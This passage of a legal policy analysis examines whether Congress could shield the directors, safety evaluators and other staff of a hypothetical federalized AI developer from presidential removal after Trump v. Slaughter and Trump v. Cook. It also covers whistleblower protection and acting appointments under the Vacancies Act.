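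Staggered terms now matter mainly when a President chooses not to use the removal power. The board would then change gradually and keep some experienced members, which a President might value in a technical organization. The terms also give the Senate a regular occasion to examine how the corporation is doing.

Voting rules could preserve a little more of the commission's value. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. If the charter required five votes to release a model's weights, the four directors from one party could not do it alone, even if the President dismissed the other three. The President would have to find a fifth director from outside the party, who might be an independent in name only, and win the Senate's consent. The rule should be easier to defend than a ban on dismissing the minority, since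 it restricts one kind of decision and leaves the President free to fire anyone.

The same rules can also weaken a regulator. Shane points out that a President can disable an agency by firing enough members to break its quorum. At the Federal AI Corporation, losing a quorum would stop new releases but might also stop the board from enforcing its licensing conditions against rivals. Congress should therefore require the extra votes only for decisions that create risk, and let a smaller number of directors suspend a license or withdraw a model.

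Published dissents depend most on the President's tolerance. When the Court decided *Slaughter*, the FTC had two commissioners left, both Republicans, so no one from the other party could write a dissent. The charter could reduce the problem by requiring the directors to publish their votes and reasons, with secrets removed, several days before a release takes effect. The President could still fire a director for voting no, but the objection would already be public, and Congress would still have time to act on it.

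## Are any leaders still protected from removal at will?

*Slaughter* lets the President dismiss anyone who heads an agency with executive power, but one part of the opinion lists officials to whom the rule may not apply. Five justices signed that part, but Justice Thomas, who agreed with the rest of the opinion, did not. If Congress wants an AI body whose leaders can refuse the President and keep their jobs, it will have to design the body to fit one of these possible exceptions.

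### What *Slaughter* left open

The broadest exception to removal at will is for bodies with no executive power, such as an agency that only gathers information for Congress. The Court also accepted that some functions may traditionally have belonged outside the executive branch. Its one example was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and only to the extent that it follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States.

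Finally, the Court put off any decision about judges who sit outside Article III, the part of the Constitution that gives most federal judges tenure for life. These include judges of the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, who serve fixed terms. A footnote hints at how the Court might treat some of them. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the Court said that the President could not dismiss a justice of the peace in the District of Columbia at will, and Chief Justice Roberts explained that such a justice exercises the District's judicial power, not the President's power. That explanation fits local and territorial judges better than judges who hear tax cases from the whole country, although in *Freytag* the Court described the Tax Court's power as judicial.

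Congress could try to use this gap to create an AI court that hears appeals from companies denied a license. The court would have to be separate from the licensing agency, because *Slaughter* treats an agency's in-house rulings as executive. Its judges could overturn a denial, but they could not run a developer or stop a release that nobody had challenged.

### *Trump v. Cook*

Lisa Cook joined the Federal Reserve's seven-member Board of Governors in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. By statute, the President may remove a governor only "for cause", which the statute does not define. On August 20, 2025, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency publicly accused Cook of having claimed two homes as her principal residence in 2021 to get better mortgage terms. Less than half an hour later, President Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" He fired her on August 25. No President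 had tried to dismiss a governor in the central bank's 111-year history. Cook denies the accusation, and prosecutors had filed no charges by mid-October 2026, according to *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026).

A trial judge ordered that Cook stay in office during her lawsuit, and the Supreme Court left that order in force, 5–4, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Roberts wrote the opinion, joined by Justice Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters. Roberts and Kavanaugh were the only justices in the majority in both cases.

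The government argued that courts could not review the President's reasons, and also that "cause" covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook argued that it covered only the grounds in other removal statutes, such as neglect of duty, and so excluded private conduct before she took office. Roberts rejected all of these positions. Courts can review the reasons, though deferentially, and the threshold for cause is "substantial". Whether the President has cause depends at least partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The main question is whether the stated cause shows unfitness for the office or is a pretext for installing someone more congenial. Roberts did not define the term further or decide whether the mortgage allegation would meet the test.

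The government lost on procedure. In *Reagan v. United States* (1901) and *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903), the Court had said that an officer with a fixed term must receive notice and a hearing before removal. Roberts presumed that Congress knew this rule when it wrote the Federal Reserve Act in 1913. The hearing can be brief and entirely in writing, but the officer must get an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A social media post calling for her resignation did not meet that standard, so the dismissal was void, though the President was free to try again.

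The administration has done so. A White House letter of August 5 repeated the allegation and gave Cook 21 days to answer in writing, according to Mena and English. In October the White House appointed a "committee of inquiry", the name President Taft gave a panel he convened before firing two customs officials. Its three members are Trump's top economic adviser, the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Trump's pick for labor secretary, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). In November Cook's lawyer called the panel a façade and said she would not appear. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives December 14 as the hearing date. Even the best-protected officials may therefore have to defend their jobs repeatedly.

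If Congress could validly protect the leaders of an AI body, the rule on hearings would probably cover them, because Roberts took it from cases about ordinary officials. The Federal AI Corporation's directors would not benefit, because their for-cause protection is almost certainly void and, as Roberts noted, a term is not really fixed if the President can end it at any time. The "substantial" threshold is less likely to apply outside the Federal Reserve, since Roberts derived it from the Fed's "unique historical status and role". An AI charter should therefore list its grounds for removal instead of relying on the word "cause".

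### The central-bank tradition

The government had not disputed that Congress could protect the Federal Reserve's governors from removal at will. Justice Thomas disputed it in his dissent, and Chief Justice Roberts replied with a history of American central banking.

During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. In 1781 it turned to the new Bank of North America, which the government partly owned but whose directors answered only to private stockholders. The First Congress gave the First Bank of the United States the same structure in 1791. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed it, wanted the bank "under a private not a public Direction". He feared that if people suspected the government of manipulating the bank, its credit would fail when the country most needed it.

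That bank's charter expired in 1811, and Congress created the Second Bank in 1816, after the War of 1812 had left the country's finances in disorder. The President appointed, and could remove, five of its 25 directors, and private stockholders chose the other 20. President Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of its charter in 1832, saying it would make "the rich richer and the potent more powerful". The United States then had no central bank until 1913, and Roberts partly blamed Jackson for the financial panics that followed.

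The Federal Reserve mixes public and private bodies. Commercial banks own its 12 regional banks, whose representatives help set interest rates, while the President appoints the governors with the Senate's consent. Roberts acknowledged that the Federal Reserve is more powerful than the early banks were. He considered it enough that the Federal Reserve preserves their underlying principle that politics should not interfere with monetary policy. Kavanaugh added that leaving the question open after *Slaughter* could have caused turmoil in the American and world economies.

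### The dissents in *Cook*

Thomas thought the mortgage allegation was plainly a cause for removal, and that the statute required no hearing because it did not mention one. He would also have held the governors' protection unconstitutional. He wrote that the early banks had no sovereign power. They did not regulate other banks or act as lender of last resort, and Hamilton had compared their rules to those of a private partnership. The Board of Governors, by contrast, can fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules and can bar people from working in banking.

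Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, objected mainly to the timing. He would have ruled on the government's request within weeks and addressed only the two issues the trial judge had decided. He thought the constitutional question was not before the Court.

Justice Barrett also thought the Court should not have reached that question. She had joined *Slaughter* in full, and she saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. *Slaughter* set a categorical rule for agencies that act against private parties, but *Cook* exempted the Federal Reserve, which is one of those agencies. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked. The Court had not said whether all of the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers were connected to monetary policy, or whether history might justify other exceptions.

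Barrett's objection is hard to answer. Roberts accepted a central-bank tradition that developed over two centuries, but in *Slaughter* he gave little weight to the tradition of independent commissions that began in 1887. The best explanation is probably that the central-bank tradition goes back to the First Congress and that unsettling it could have damaged the economy immediately. A new AI body would have neither that history nor that immediate economic risk to support protecting its leaders.

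The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes *Cook* as the only exception to *Slaughter* so far, and suggests that the Court might judge other bodies by whether they have founding-era counterparts. Any new exception would probably need the votes of both Roberts and Kavanaugh, unless one of the *Cook* dissenters changed sides.

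### An AI corporation modeled on the First Bank

Suppose Congress rewrote the Federal AI Corporation's charter to match those of the early banks. The government would own a minority of the stock. Private stockholders would elect 20 of the 25 directors, and the President would appoint the other five and could dismiss them at will, as at the Second Bank. The corporation would train models and sell access to them, and the Pentagon would buy from it under contract. It would have no power to license other developers, make rules for them or sue them on the government's behalf.

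The argument for this design is that the directors would probably not be officers of the United States under the Amtrak cases, because the government would not appoint most of them or control the company. If so, Congress would not be restricting the President's removal power, which does not cover people in private jobs. In this respect the corporation would be easier to defend than the Federal Reserve, whose governors are plainly federal officers. Hamilton defended the First Bank's powers on the ground that they would "only concern the disposition of its own property", and the same could be said of a company that only builds and sells models. Thomas, the strictest of the justices on this subject, accepted that a bank of that kind had no executive power.

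Hamilton's reason for private control also seems to apply to AI. Millions of people might ask a federal model about a tax dispute or an election, and they would want to know that the administration had not adjusted its answers. Suspicion alone could drive users away, just as Hamilton feared it would ruin the bank's credit.

But *Cook* is a ruling about monetary policy. In a footnote, Roberts took care not to suggest that Congress could give even the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". So Congress probably could not protect an AI regulator's leaders from removal at will by placing the regulator inside the Federal Reserve. Public suspicion of political influence is also too broad a reason for protection. People have reason to worry about such influence over antitrust cases and consumer protection too, and the Court still gave the President control of the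 FTC.

There is also no founding-era tradition of independent control over a strategic technology. When Congress established national armories in 1794 to make weapons, it had the President appoint their superintendents. The Sinking Fund Commission, a debt commission of 1790, and the Mint Board, which inspected new coinage from 1792, consisted mostly of cabinet secretaries whom the President could fire. The Chief Justice sat on both, but the Supreme Court reasoned in *Slaughter* that the President could have excluded him from either. A third body, which settled Revolutionary War debts, had only presidential appointees, and its statute did not limit their removal. *Slaughter*'s dissenters read some of this evidence differently, but none of it shows Congress putting a weapon or an invention outside the President's control.

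This reply makes a new historical exception for AI very unlikely. It does less damage to the argument that the private directors are not officers, because that argument needs no exception. But the argument does require the government to really give up control. If Congress seized the company, set its mission in detail and paid for most of its computing, a court could decide that the government controlled it in practice, whoever elected the board. The directors might then be improperly appointed officers, which would be worse for the corporation than losing their protection from removal.

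This design also faces a practical objection. People who want a takeover usually want the public to have a say in which models the developer releases, a share of the profits, or both. The government would have five of the 25 votes. The other directors would answer to investors, who might want to release a profitable model over the government's safety objections, and who would receive most of the profits. Jackson's complaint about the Second Bank would apply here too. The government could get a similar position by buying a minority stake instead of seizing the developer.

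Congress could write some restrictions into the charter, such as a ban on releasing model weights or an expiry date like the one that ended the First Bank. Clear rules like these might work without an official to apply them. But a rule against releasing "unsafe" models requires someone to judge what is unsafe. A federal official who made that judgment would be exercising executive power, and the President would almost certainly have to be able to dismiss them. If the private directors made it, investors would have the final say.

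### A body that can only investigate

Congress has a better chance of protecting an AI institute's members from removal at will if the institute only tests models, investigates accidents and advises Congress, because that work falls within the broadest category of work that *Slaughter* left open. The members could serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause.

If the institute could order companies to hand over unreleased models or face fines, it would be acting against private parties much as the FTC does. It would be safer for the institute to rely on voluntary agreements or ask a congressional committee to issue a subpoena, though companies might refuse to sign an agreement or delay complying with a subpoena.

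The institute also could not block a release. If a statute barred the sale of a frontier model until the institute published its report, the institute could effectively veto the release by never publishing. Congress could instead impose the delay itself through a fixed waiting period, say 30 days from the date a developer submits a model for testing. The institute could use that time to warn the public, but the model could go on sale when the 30 days ended, whatever the report said.

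That may still be worth having, because an official who works for the President might be fired for publishing an unwelcome test result, whereas the institute's members could publish it and keep their jobs.

| Design | Could Congress protect its leaders from removal at will? | How sure is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal AI Corporation as drafted, with power to license rivals | No | Almost certain |
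| A government-controlled corporation that only builds and sells models | Probably not | Moderately sure; the Court has not defined the limits of executive power |
| A mixed-ownership corporation with mostly private directors and no regulatory power | The private directors would probably need no protection, because they would not be officers; the President could dismiss the government's directors | Moderately sure, if the government really gives up control |
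| The same mixed-ownership corporation with power to license rivals | No, and letting it regulate competitors would probably violate due process | Very sure |
| An AI licensing office inside the Federal Reserve | Probably not | Fairly sure, given the footnote in *Cook* |
| A separate court for appeals over AI licenses | Possibly | Unsure; the Court expressly left the question open |
| An institute that tests models and reports, with no power to block a release | Probably yes | Fairly sure, if it cannot compel companies to cooperate |

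## Can officials below the top be protected?

The President could almost certainly dismiss the Federal AI Corporation's directors at will, but officials below them would usually be the first to learn that something had gone wrong. A safety chief might find a week before a planned release that a model can help untrained people make a pathogen, or a security chief might find that somebody has copied the weights. The board needs to hear about such problems quickly, and people are slower to report them if they could lose their jobs.

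Many federal workers already have that fear. Bednar (2026) reports in *Slaughter's Silence* that only 22.5 percent of federal employees felt confident that they could report suspected lawbreaking without retaliation, down from 72 percent in 2024. The two surveys may not have reached the same mix of people, but the gap is very large. Bednar blames falling morale on the administration's wider treatment of the civil service and thinks *Slaughter* adds to the insecurity.

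### Perkins and Morrison

The law on lower officials is older than the law on commissioners and rests on a different part of the Constitution, the Appointments Clause. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Navy had discharged a cadet engineer to save money, although a statute allowed this only if he failed an examination or a court-martial found misconduct, and neither had happened. The Supreme Court ruled for Perkins, holding that when Congress lets a department head appoint an inferior officer, Congress may "limit and restrict the power of removal as it deems best". The clause lets Congress decide whether department heads can appoint inferior officers at all, so Congress can attach conditions to that power.

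This reasoning does not cover an inferior officer whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Frank Myers, the postmaster whom President Wilson fired, was such an officer, so Chief Justice Taft could rule against him while accepting *Perkins*. If an AI charter required Senate confirmation for the release director, Congress would gain some influence over who got the job but probably lose the power to protect that person from dismissal.

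In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court asked whether a limit on removal impeded the President's ability to perform his constitutional duty. It upheld the independent counsel's protection because her job was narrow and temporary, she made no policy for the government, and the Attorney General could still dismiss her for misconduct. Justice Scalia dissented because he thought prosecution belonged wholly to the President and the counsel had no real superior, but he agreed that Congress could protect officers who did have one.

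The Court has since described these cases narrowly. In *Seila Law* (2020), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the exception covers "inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority". *Perkins* contains no such limit, but the government now relies on the phrase in most of its arguments for dismissing senior officials.

### Counting the layers

*Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) added another limit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could dismiss members of the accounting oversight board only for serious failings, such as a willful violation of the law. The Court assumed that the President could dismiss the SEC's commissioners only for cause. The board's members therefore had two layers of protection, and the Court struck down the lower one by five votes to four.

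Roberts reasoned that with one layer of protection, the President can still hold someone responsible. If the Attorney General wrongly keeps a bad prosecutor, the President can fire the Attorney General. With two layers, the SEC decides whether a board member has given cause for dismissal, and the President cannot fire the commissioners merely for deciding wrongly. No one the President controls is then answerable for the board. Roberts also saw no stopping point, since if Congress could add a second layer, it could add a third.

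Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the lower layer of protection made little difference to the President. Even if the commissioners could dismiss board members at will, the President could not make them do it. This is a good objection to the Court's remedy, but it is much weaker now that the President can probably dismiss the commissioners too.

Each link in the chain of command from the President down counts as one layer if the superior needs a reason to dismiss the subordinate.

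| Chain of command | First link | Second link | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President → Attorney General → independent counsel | At will | For cause | One | Upheld in 1988 |
| President → SEC → accounting oversight board | For cause | For cause | Two | Struck down in 2010 |
| President → National Labor Relations Board → its administrative judges, before *Slaughter* | For cause | For cause | Two | Probably unlawful, according to a federal appeals court in 2025 |
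| President → Federal AI Corporation's board → a protected release director, as a charter might provide | For cause | For cause | Two | Unlawful under the 2010 rule |
| The same chain with a board that the President can dismiss at will | At will | For cause | One | Unsettled |

*Slaughter* therefore makes removal protection for lower officials easier to defend in one respect, because once the directors lose their protection, a release director's is the only layer left. Congress would do better to make the directors removable at will in the charter, so that nobody has to litigate their status before the release director's is clear.

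### Administrative judges

Many agencies employ administrative law judges, who hold hearings and make initial decisions in their agencies' own cases. An agency can usually dismiss one only for good cause, and only if the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that hears federal employment disputes, agrees that the cause exists. The Court said in a footnote in *Free Enterprise Fund* that its holding did not address these judges, noting that many of them decide cases instead of enforcing the law.

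The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, extended the ruling to agency judges in *Jarkesy v. SEC* (2022). George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, had lost a fraud case before an SEC judge. The court held that the judge's protection from removal was unconstitutional because the SEC's commissioners and the merit board's members were also protected. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2024 because Jarkesy had a right to a jury, and did not decide the removal question. The Ninth Circuit had already upheld the protection of judges who hear benefit claims at the Labor Department, so the appeals courts disagreed.

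In *SpaceX v. NLRB* (2025), the Fifth Circuit went further. It kept National Labor Relations Board cases against SpaceX and two other companies on hold because the protection from removal of both the board's members and its judges was probably unlawful. The court considered having to appear before an improperly protected official an injury in itself. If the Federal AI Corporation denied a company a license, the company could make the same argument before its hearing began.

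The two-layer objection has lost much of its force because the President can now dismiss the members of the merit board at will. The D.C. Circuit had ruled that way, and the Supreme Court refused to review the ruling the day after *Slaughter*. But the dispute is now about whether even one layer is lawful. The merit board has held that immigration judges' civil service protection is unconstitutional, even though they work under the Attorney General, whom the President can always dismiss. According to Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power*, the board limited its ruling to the immigration judges before it, but one employment lawyer expected it to reach every administrative law judge.

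### What *Slaughter* left open

The Court did not decide whether the President may personally dismiss an inferior officer whom someone else appointed, or whether Congress may still require cause for the dismissal. The Congressional Research Service considers both questions open. Under the traditional rule, which the Court recognized in the early nineteenth century, the power to remove an officer belongs to whoever appointed that officer, unless a statute provides otherwise. Judge Katsas relied on that rule in the Inter-American Foundation case, before *Slaughter*.

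The difference matters even when the President controls the superior. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the Watergate special prosecutor fired, and the Attorney General and his deputy both resigned rather than do it. The third official in line fired him, but the resignations drew national attention to the dismissal. A President who had to go through the corporation's board to remove a release director might need to replace several board members, and each replacement would draw attention to the reason.

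The government's best argument rests on Roberts's wording. He wrote that "[s]ubordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him," and did not limit the sentence to principal officers. He also quoted Madison's remark that the lowest officers, the middle grade and the highest should all depend on the President. Myers was an inferior officer. Law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the language was broad enough to give the President direct control over nearly all federal employees.

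The case against that reading has more legal support. The Supreme Court wrote that it was not determining "the fate of officials not before us", and Bednar points out that the majority did not cite *Perkins*, let alone overrule it. Justice Gorsuch's concurrence describes the ruling as one about principal officers. The argument for presidential control is also weaker for inferior officers, because they already have a superior who can overrule their decisions and whom the President can fire.

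Bednar nevertheless worries that *Slaughter* contains no reassurance about the civil service, although the dissent raised the issue. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, Roberts had expressly denied casting doubt on the civil service, and the Court included similar reassurances in several later cases.

Federal trial judges have so far mostly sided with the officials. In *Comans v. Executive Office of the President*, Judge Nachmanoff ruled in July 2026 for Mary Comans, whom the administration had fired as chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. He held that *Perkins* survived the Supreme Court's ruling and protected her whether she was an inferior officer or an employee. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth 2026) calls it the first civil service decision to address these questions since that ruling.

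Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York and a daughter of the former FBI director James Comey, won a ruling in October that her firing was unlawful. The Justice Department had dismissed her by email, citing only Article II and the laws of the United States. It argued that Congress could not limit the removal of prosecutors at all, because they exercise power that belongs to the President alone. Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, rejected that argument because nearly two centuries of precedent allowed Congress to restrict the removal of inferior officers, and a trial judge could not discard that precedent. The department plans to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026).

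In early December another judge let a fired immigration judge's lawsuit proceed (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). The more important case is *Jackler and Jaroch*, in which two immigration judges are appealing the merit board's ruling. The full Federal Circuit, which reviews the board's decisions, has agreed to hear the case (Law360, *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*), with argument due by late December. In a brief for the two judges, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) argue that the board's test would leave no inferior officer with any protection.

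These scholars are therefore also advocates, but their reading of *Perkins* seems right, and lower courts will probably keep following it. The Supreme Court is harder to predict. If it narrows *Perkins*, it seems likely to start with officers who make policy, because the *Seila Law* phrase already excludes them.

### Ordinary civil servants

For much of the nineteenth century, a new administration could replace federal workers with its own supporters. The Pendleton Act of 1883 barred officials from forcing civil servants to do political work. In 1897, President McKinley required just cause, notice and a chance to respond before a removal, and Congress put those rules into law in 1912, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Comey v. Department of Justice*.

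Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, an agency can dismiss a covered employee "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". This standard is looser than neglect of duty or malfeasance, since poor work can be enough. The employee gets notice and a chance to answer, and can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Civil service protection should be the form of tenure safest from constitutional challenge, because these employees have little or no power of their own and so many of them depend on it.

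The administration has meanwhile reduced civil service protection without winning that argument. In June 2026, President Trump moved close to 8,000 positions into Schedule Policy/Career, a category for jobs that the administration considers policy-related (Bogardus 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). People in these jobs lose most of their protection from dismissal. Agencies had one week to make the change (Wagner 2026, *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*).

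The list is growing. By August the State Department was looking for more jobs to convert (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, had by then found agencies advertising vacancies in the new category (Wagner, 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*). The administration has even converted the lawyers who draft the merit board's decisions.

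That last change affects everyone else, because employees must normally take their cases to the board first. Comans and Comey could go straight to federal court only because the government had fired them under Article II instead of the civil service statute. If an agency cites the statute and gives even a weak reason, the employee will probably have to go first to a board whose members the President can dismiss.

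### Four jobs at the Federal AI Corporation

Congress could try to protect the release director by letting the board appoint the director and dismiss them only for cause. That should be lawful under *Perkins*, but the director has some of the most consequential discretion in the corporation, which is hard to reconcile with "limited duties and no policymaking". Letting the board fully review the director's decisions would help. In *Arthrex*, the Court left the patent judges' civil service protection in place but gave their superior the power to reverse them. So if the director keeps for-cause protection, Congress should not also limit the board's review by requiring it to accept the director's findings.

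Courts would be more likely to uphold removal protection if Congress separated the job of reporting on a model's dangers from the job of deciding whether to release it. A chief safety evaluator who tested models and reported the results to the board, but had no power to approve or block anything, would qualify for protection even under the narrow reading of *Morrison*. The charter could forbid the board to dismiss the evaluator because of a finding but allow dismissal for incompetence or concealing results.

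A voting requirement could protect the inspector general. At some federal bodies with a board, the board can dismiss the inspector general only if two-thirds of its members agree in writing, and it must notify Congress. At the corporation, that would mean five of seven directors. Because the rule does not require cause, it is easier to defend than for-cause tenure, though a President could still replace directors until five agreed.

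If the corporation kept its licensing power, it would need an internal judge to hear appeals from rivals refused a license. Of the three officers, this judge has the best practical claim to protection, because no applicant would trust a judge whom a competitor's board could fire for ruling the wrong way. With directors removable at will, the judge would have one layer of protection from removal. Under *Arthrex*, the directors would have to be able to review the judge's decisions, so the competitor would still have the final word. The merit board's ruling on immigration judges is also aimed at officials of this kind.

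As an employee, a safety researcher has the strongest constitutional position of the four, but some practical weaknesses. Congress often exempts government corporations from parts of the civil service laws to let them hire faster, as it did with the Tennessee Valley Authority. The charter would therefore have to apply the removal rules explicitly. New federal employees also usually wait one or two years before they can appeal a dismissal. Unless the charter counted time at the seized company toward that period, nearly the whole staff could start without appeal rights. In 2025 the administration fired thousands of such recent hires. Judge Alsup found the dismissals unlawful but did not order reinstatement, because the workers had moved on and many of their posts no longer existed.

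The administration might also reclassify a researcher who advises on release policy. The charter could prevent that by stating that testing a model and reporting the results is not policy work.

### Whistleblower protection

Tenure requires the employer to justify any dismissal, so a tenured researcher can make the corporation prove that their work was poor. Whistleblower law prohibits only retaliation for protected disclosures. A researcher with no other protection must first show that they made such a disclosure and that it contributed to the dismissal. The corporation then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

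The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is evidence of a violation of law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". This part of the law applies to government corporations even where other personnel rules do not. A researcher who reported that a model gave working instructions for a pathogen would probably be protected, but one who argued that the corporation was releasing models too fast, without pointing to a specific danger, might not be, and could easily lose their job for being difficult.

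Safety staff are harder to protect because reporting danger is their job. The First Amendment generally does not protect what public employees write as part of their official duties. Congress has extended the whistleblower statute to such reports, but people whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must meet a stricter standard of proof. A charter could remove doubt about their protection by covering every safety report, including routine ones.

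Secrecy also limits where employees can report concerns. An employee may not give classified information to the press, but can take it to an inspector general or, through approved routes, to Congress. Much of a federalized AI developer's work could be classified, so inspectors general and Congress would need staff who understand the models. The statute also excludes some policy-making positions, and the President can exempt agencies whose main work is foreign intelligence. Moving researchers into Schedule Policy/Career, or the corporation into the intelligence community, could therefore remove both forms of protection at once.

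Whistleblower law should survive a broad reading of *Slaughter* more easily than tenure does, since it leaves the President free to dismiss people for any lawful reason. The government could still argue that no statute can limit a dismissal made under Article II. Comey separately claims that her dismissal violated the First Amendment, which the President's removal power should not override. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* lists that claim as undecided in November 2026.

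Both forms of protection are slow. Comey won 15 months after her dismissal, and the judge awarded back pay only up to the date she took another job. A safety researcher who won on the same timetable would do so long after the model had gone into use. The charter could instead require the corporation to send any unresolved safety report to the full board and the relevant congressional committees before releasing a model, whether or not the report's author still worked there.

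## Who is in charge on the first day?

The Federal AI Corporation's board would appoint the release director and the safety evaluator, but on the day of the seizure the board would be empty. The government could take control of a developer's offices and computers within hours, while filling the board's seven seats would require seven nominations and seven Senate votes. President Obama nominated Richard Cordray as the first director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2011, and the Senate confirmed him two years later. His confirmation fight was unusually bitter, but the Partnership for Public Service's *Updating the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* notes that posts may go months or years without the President's nominee in place.

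Until the directors took office, nobody could hire the chief executive, appoint the release director or grant a license. The lack of licenses could do the most damage, because if the charter's ban on unlicensed rivals took effect on the first day, every other American developer would have to stop building frontier models or break the law. Congress should delay the ban until someone can lawfully issue licenses.

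### How the Vacancies Act works

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 allows acting officials, who temporarily perform the duties of a vacant office, to fill Senate-confirmed posts in executive agencies, including government corporations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026), the Act is generally the only way to authorize acting service unless another statute expressly provides for it. The Act would not apply to the corporation's chief executive or release director, because the Senate does not confirm them.

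By default, the "first assistant", usually the deputy, becomes acting head. The President can instead pick someone whom the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee who worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy. On its first day, a new corporation would have no first assistant and no employee with 90 days' service. The President could therefore choose only among officials the Senate had already confirmed, which would rule out the seized company's chief executive.

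An acting official may serve for 210 days from the date of the vacancy, and changing the acting official does not restart the count. Once the President sends the Senate a nominee for the permanent job, the acting official may stay while the nomination is pending. If the nomination fails, another 210 days begin. A second nomination works the same way, but a third adds no time. Posts vacant in the first 60 days after an inauguration have a limit roughly 90 days longer, but that would not matter in 2027.

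A person nominated for a post usually cannot also serve as its acting official. In 2010 President Obama chose Lafe Solomon as acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, and in January 2011 he nominated him for the permanent job. An ambulance company that faced a complaint from Solomon's office argued that he could no longer act once he was nominated. The government replied that the bar applied only to first assistants, and Solomon had never been one. In *NLRB v. SW General* (2017), the Supreme Court held 6–2 that the bar applied to all three groups of people eligible to be acting officials. The main exception is for a nominee who was first assistant for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

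If someone serves in an office in breach of these rules, their official actions have "no force or effect", and the agency cannot ratify them later. Someone harmed by an action usually has to sue to enforce this. The rule covers only duties that a statute or regulation requires that officer alone to perform, and courts disagree about which duties those are. Some trial judges count every duty that the law assigns to a single officer. Several appeals courts exclude any duty that the officer could have delegated, though one of them admitted that this makes the Act's scope "vanishingly small".

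### Boards and brand-new offices

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act excludes members of multimember boards that govern independent agencies or government corporations, so the President could not use it to name acting directors of the Federal AI Corporation. The exclusion may not cover someone who sits on the board because they hold a separate Senate-confirmed office, as the president of the Export-Import Bank does. If Congress made the corporation's chair a separate office of this kind, the President might be able to name an acting chair under the Act.

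A chair's office would still face the other gap, because the Act applies when an officer "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, and nobody has yet held a new office. The 90-day service requirement also makes little sense for an agency that did not exist 90 days earlier. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it wrote a separate provision that let the President assign Senate-confirmed officials to act in the new posts. It would have had much less reason to do so if the Vacancies Act already covered them. One can argue that an empty office needs a caretaker whether or not anyone has held it, and that Congress wanted one general rule for temporary service. Even so, a President who relied on the Act for a new AI post would be taking a serious legal risk.

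The Constitution may also limit acting service in the top jobs. In *United States v. Eaton* (1898), the Supreme Court allowed a vice-consul in Siam to stand in for a sick consul "under special and temporary conditions". Justice Thomas, concurring in *SW General*, thought the Appointments Clause probably barred Solomon's service. The Court has not adopted his view, but two years of acting leadership at a frontier developer would be much harder to defend under *Eaton* than two months.

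### The Inter-American Foundation

President Trump has tried to fill an empty board without relying on the Vacancies Act. In February 2025 he dismissed every director of the Inter-American Foundation, as its statute allowed, and named Pete Marocco as an acting director. Marocco then made himself chair and head of the foundation, according to Lawfare. The government claimed that Article II gives the President an inherent power to make such temporary appointments, and the Office of Legal Counsel supported the claim in a March 2025 opinion.

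The courts that have reached the merits have rejected the claim. When the D.C. Circuit left the foundation's chief executive, Sara Aviel, in her job in June 2025, Judge Katsas considered the claim "unlikely to succeed". In August the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declared that the Vacancies Act did not permit acting members of the board either. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the government's appeal against the preliminary order that September, so Aviel's victory stands. In March 2026 the plaintiffs in *Rural Development Innovations Limited v. Marocco* also won their challenge to Marocco's appointment, but the judge rejected part of their challenge to his actions in office.

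The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the President has inherent power to appoint acting officers. The government can now cite the broad view of Article II in *Slaughter*, but that case concerned removal, not appointment. The President therefore probably could not fill the Federal AI Corporation's empty seats with acting directors on this theory either.

### Acting US attorneys

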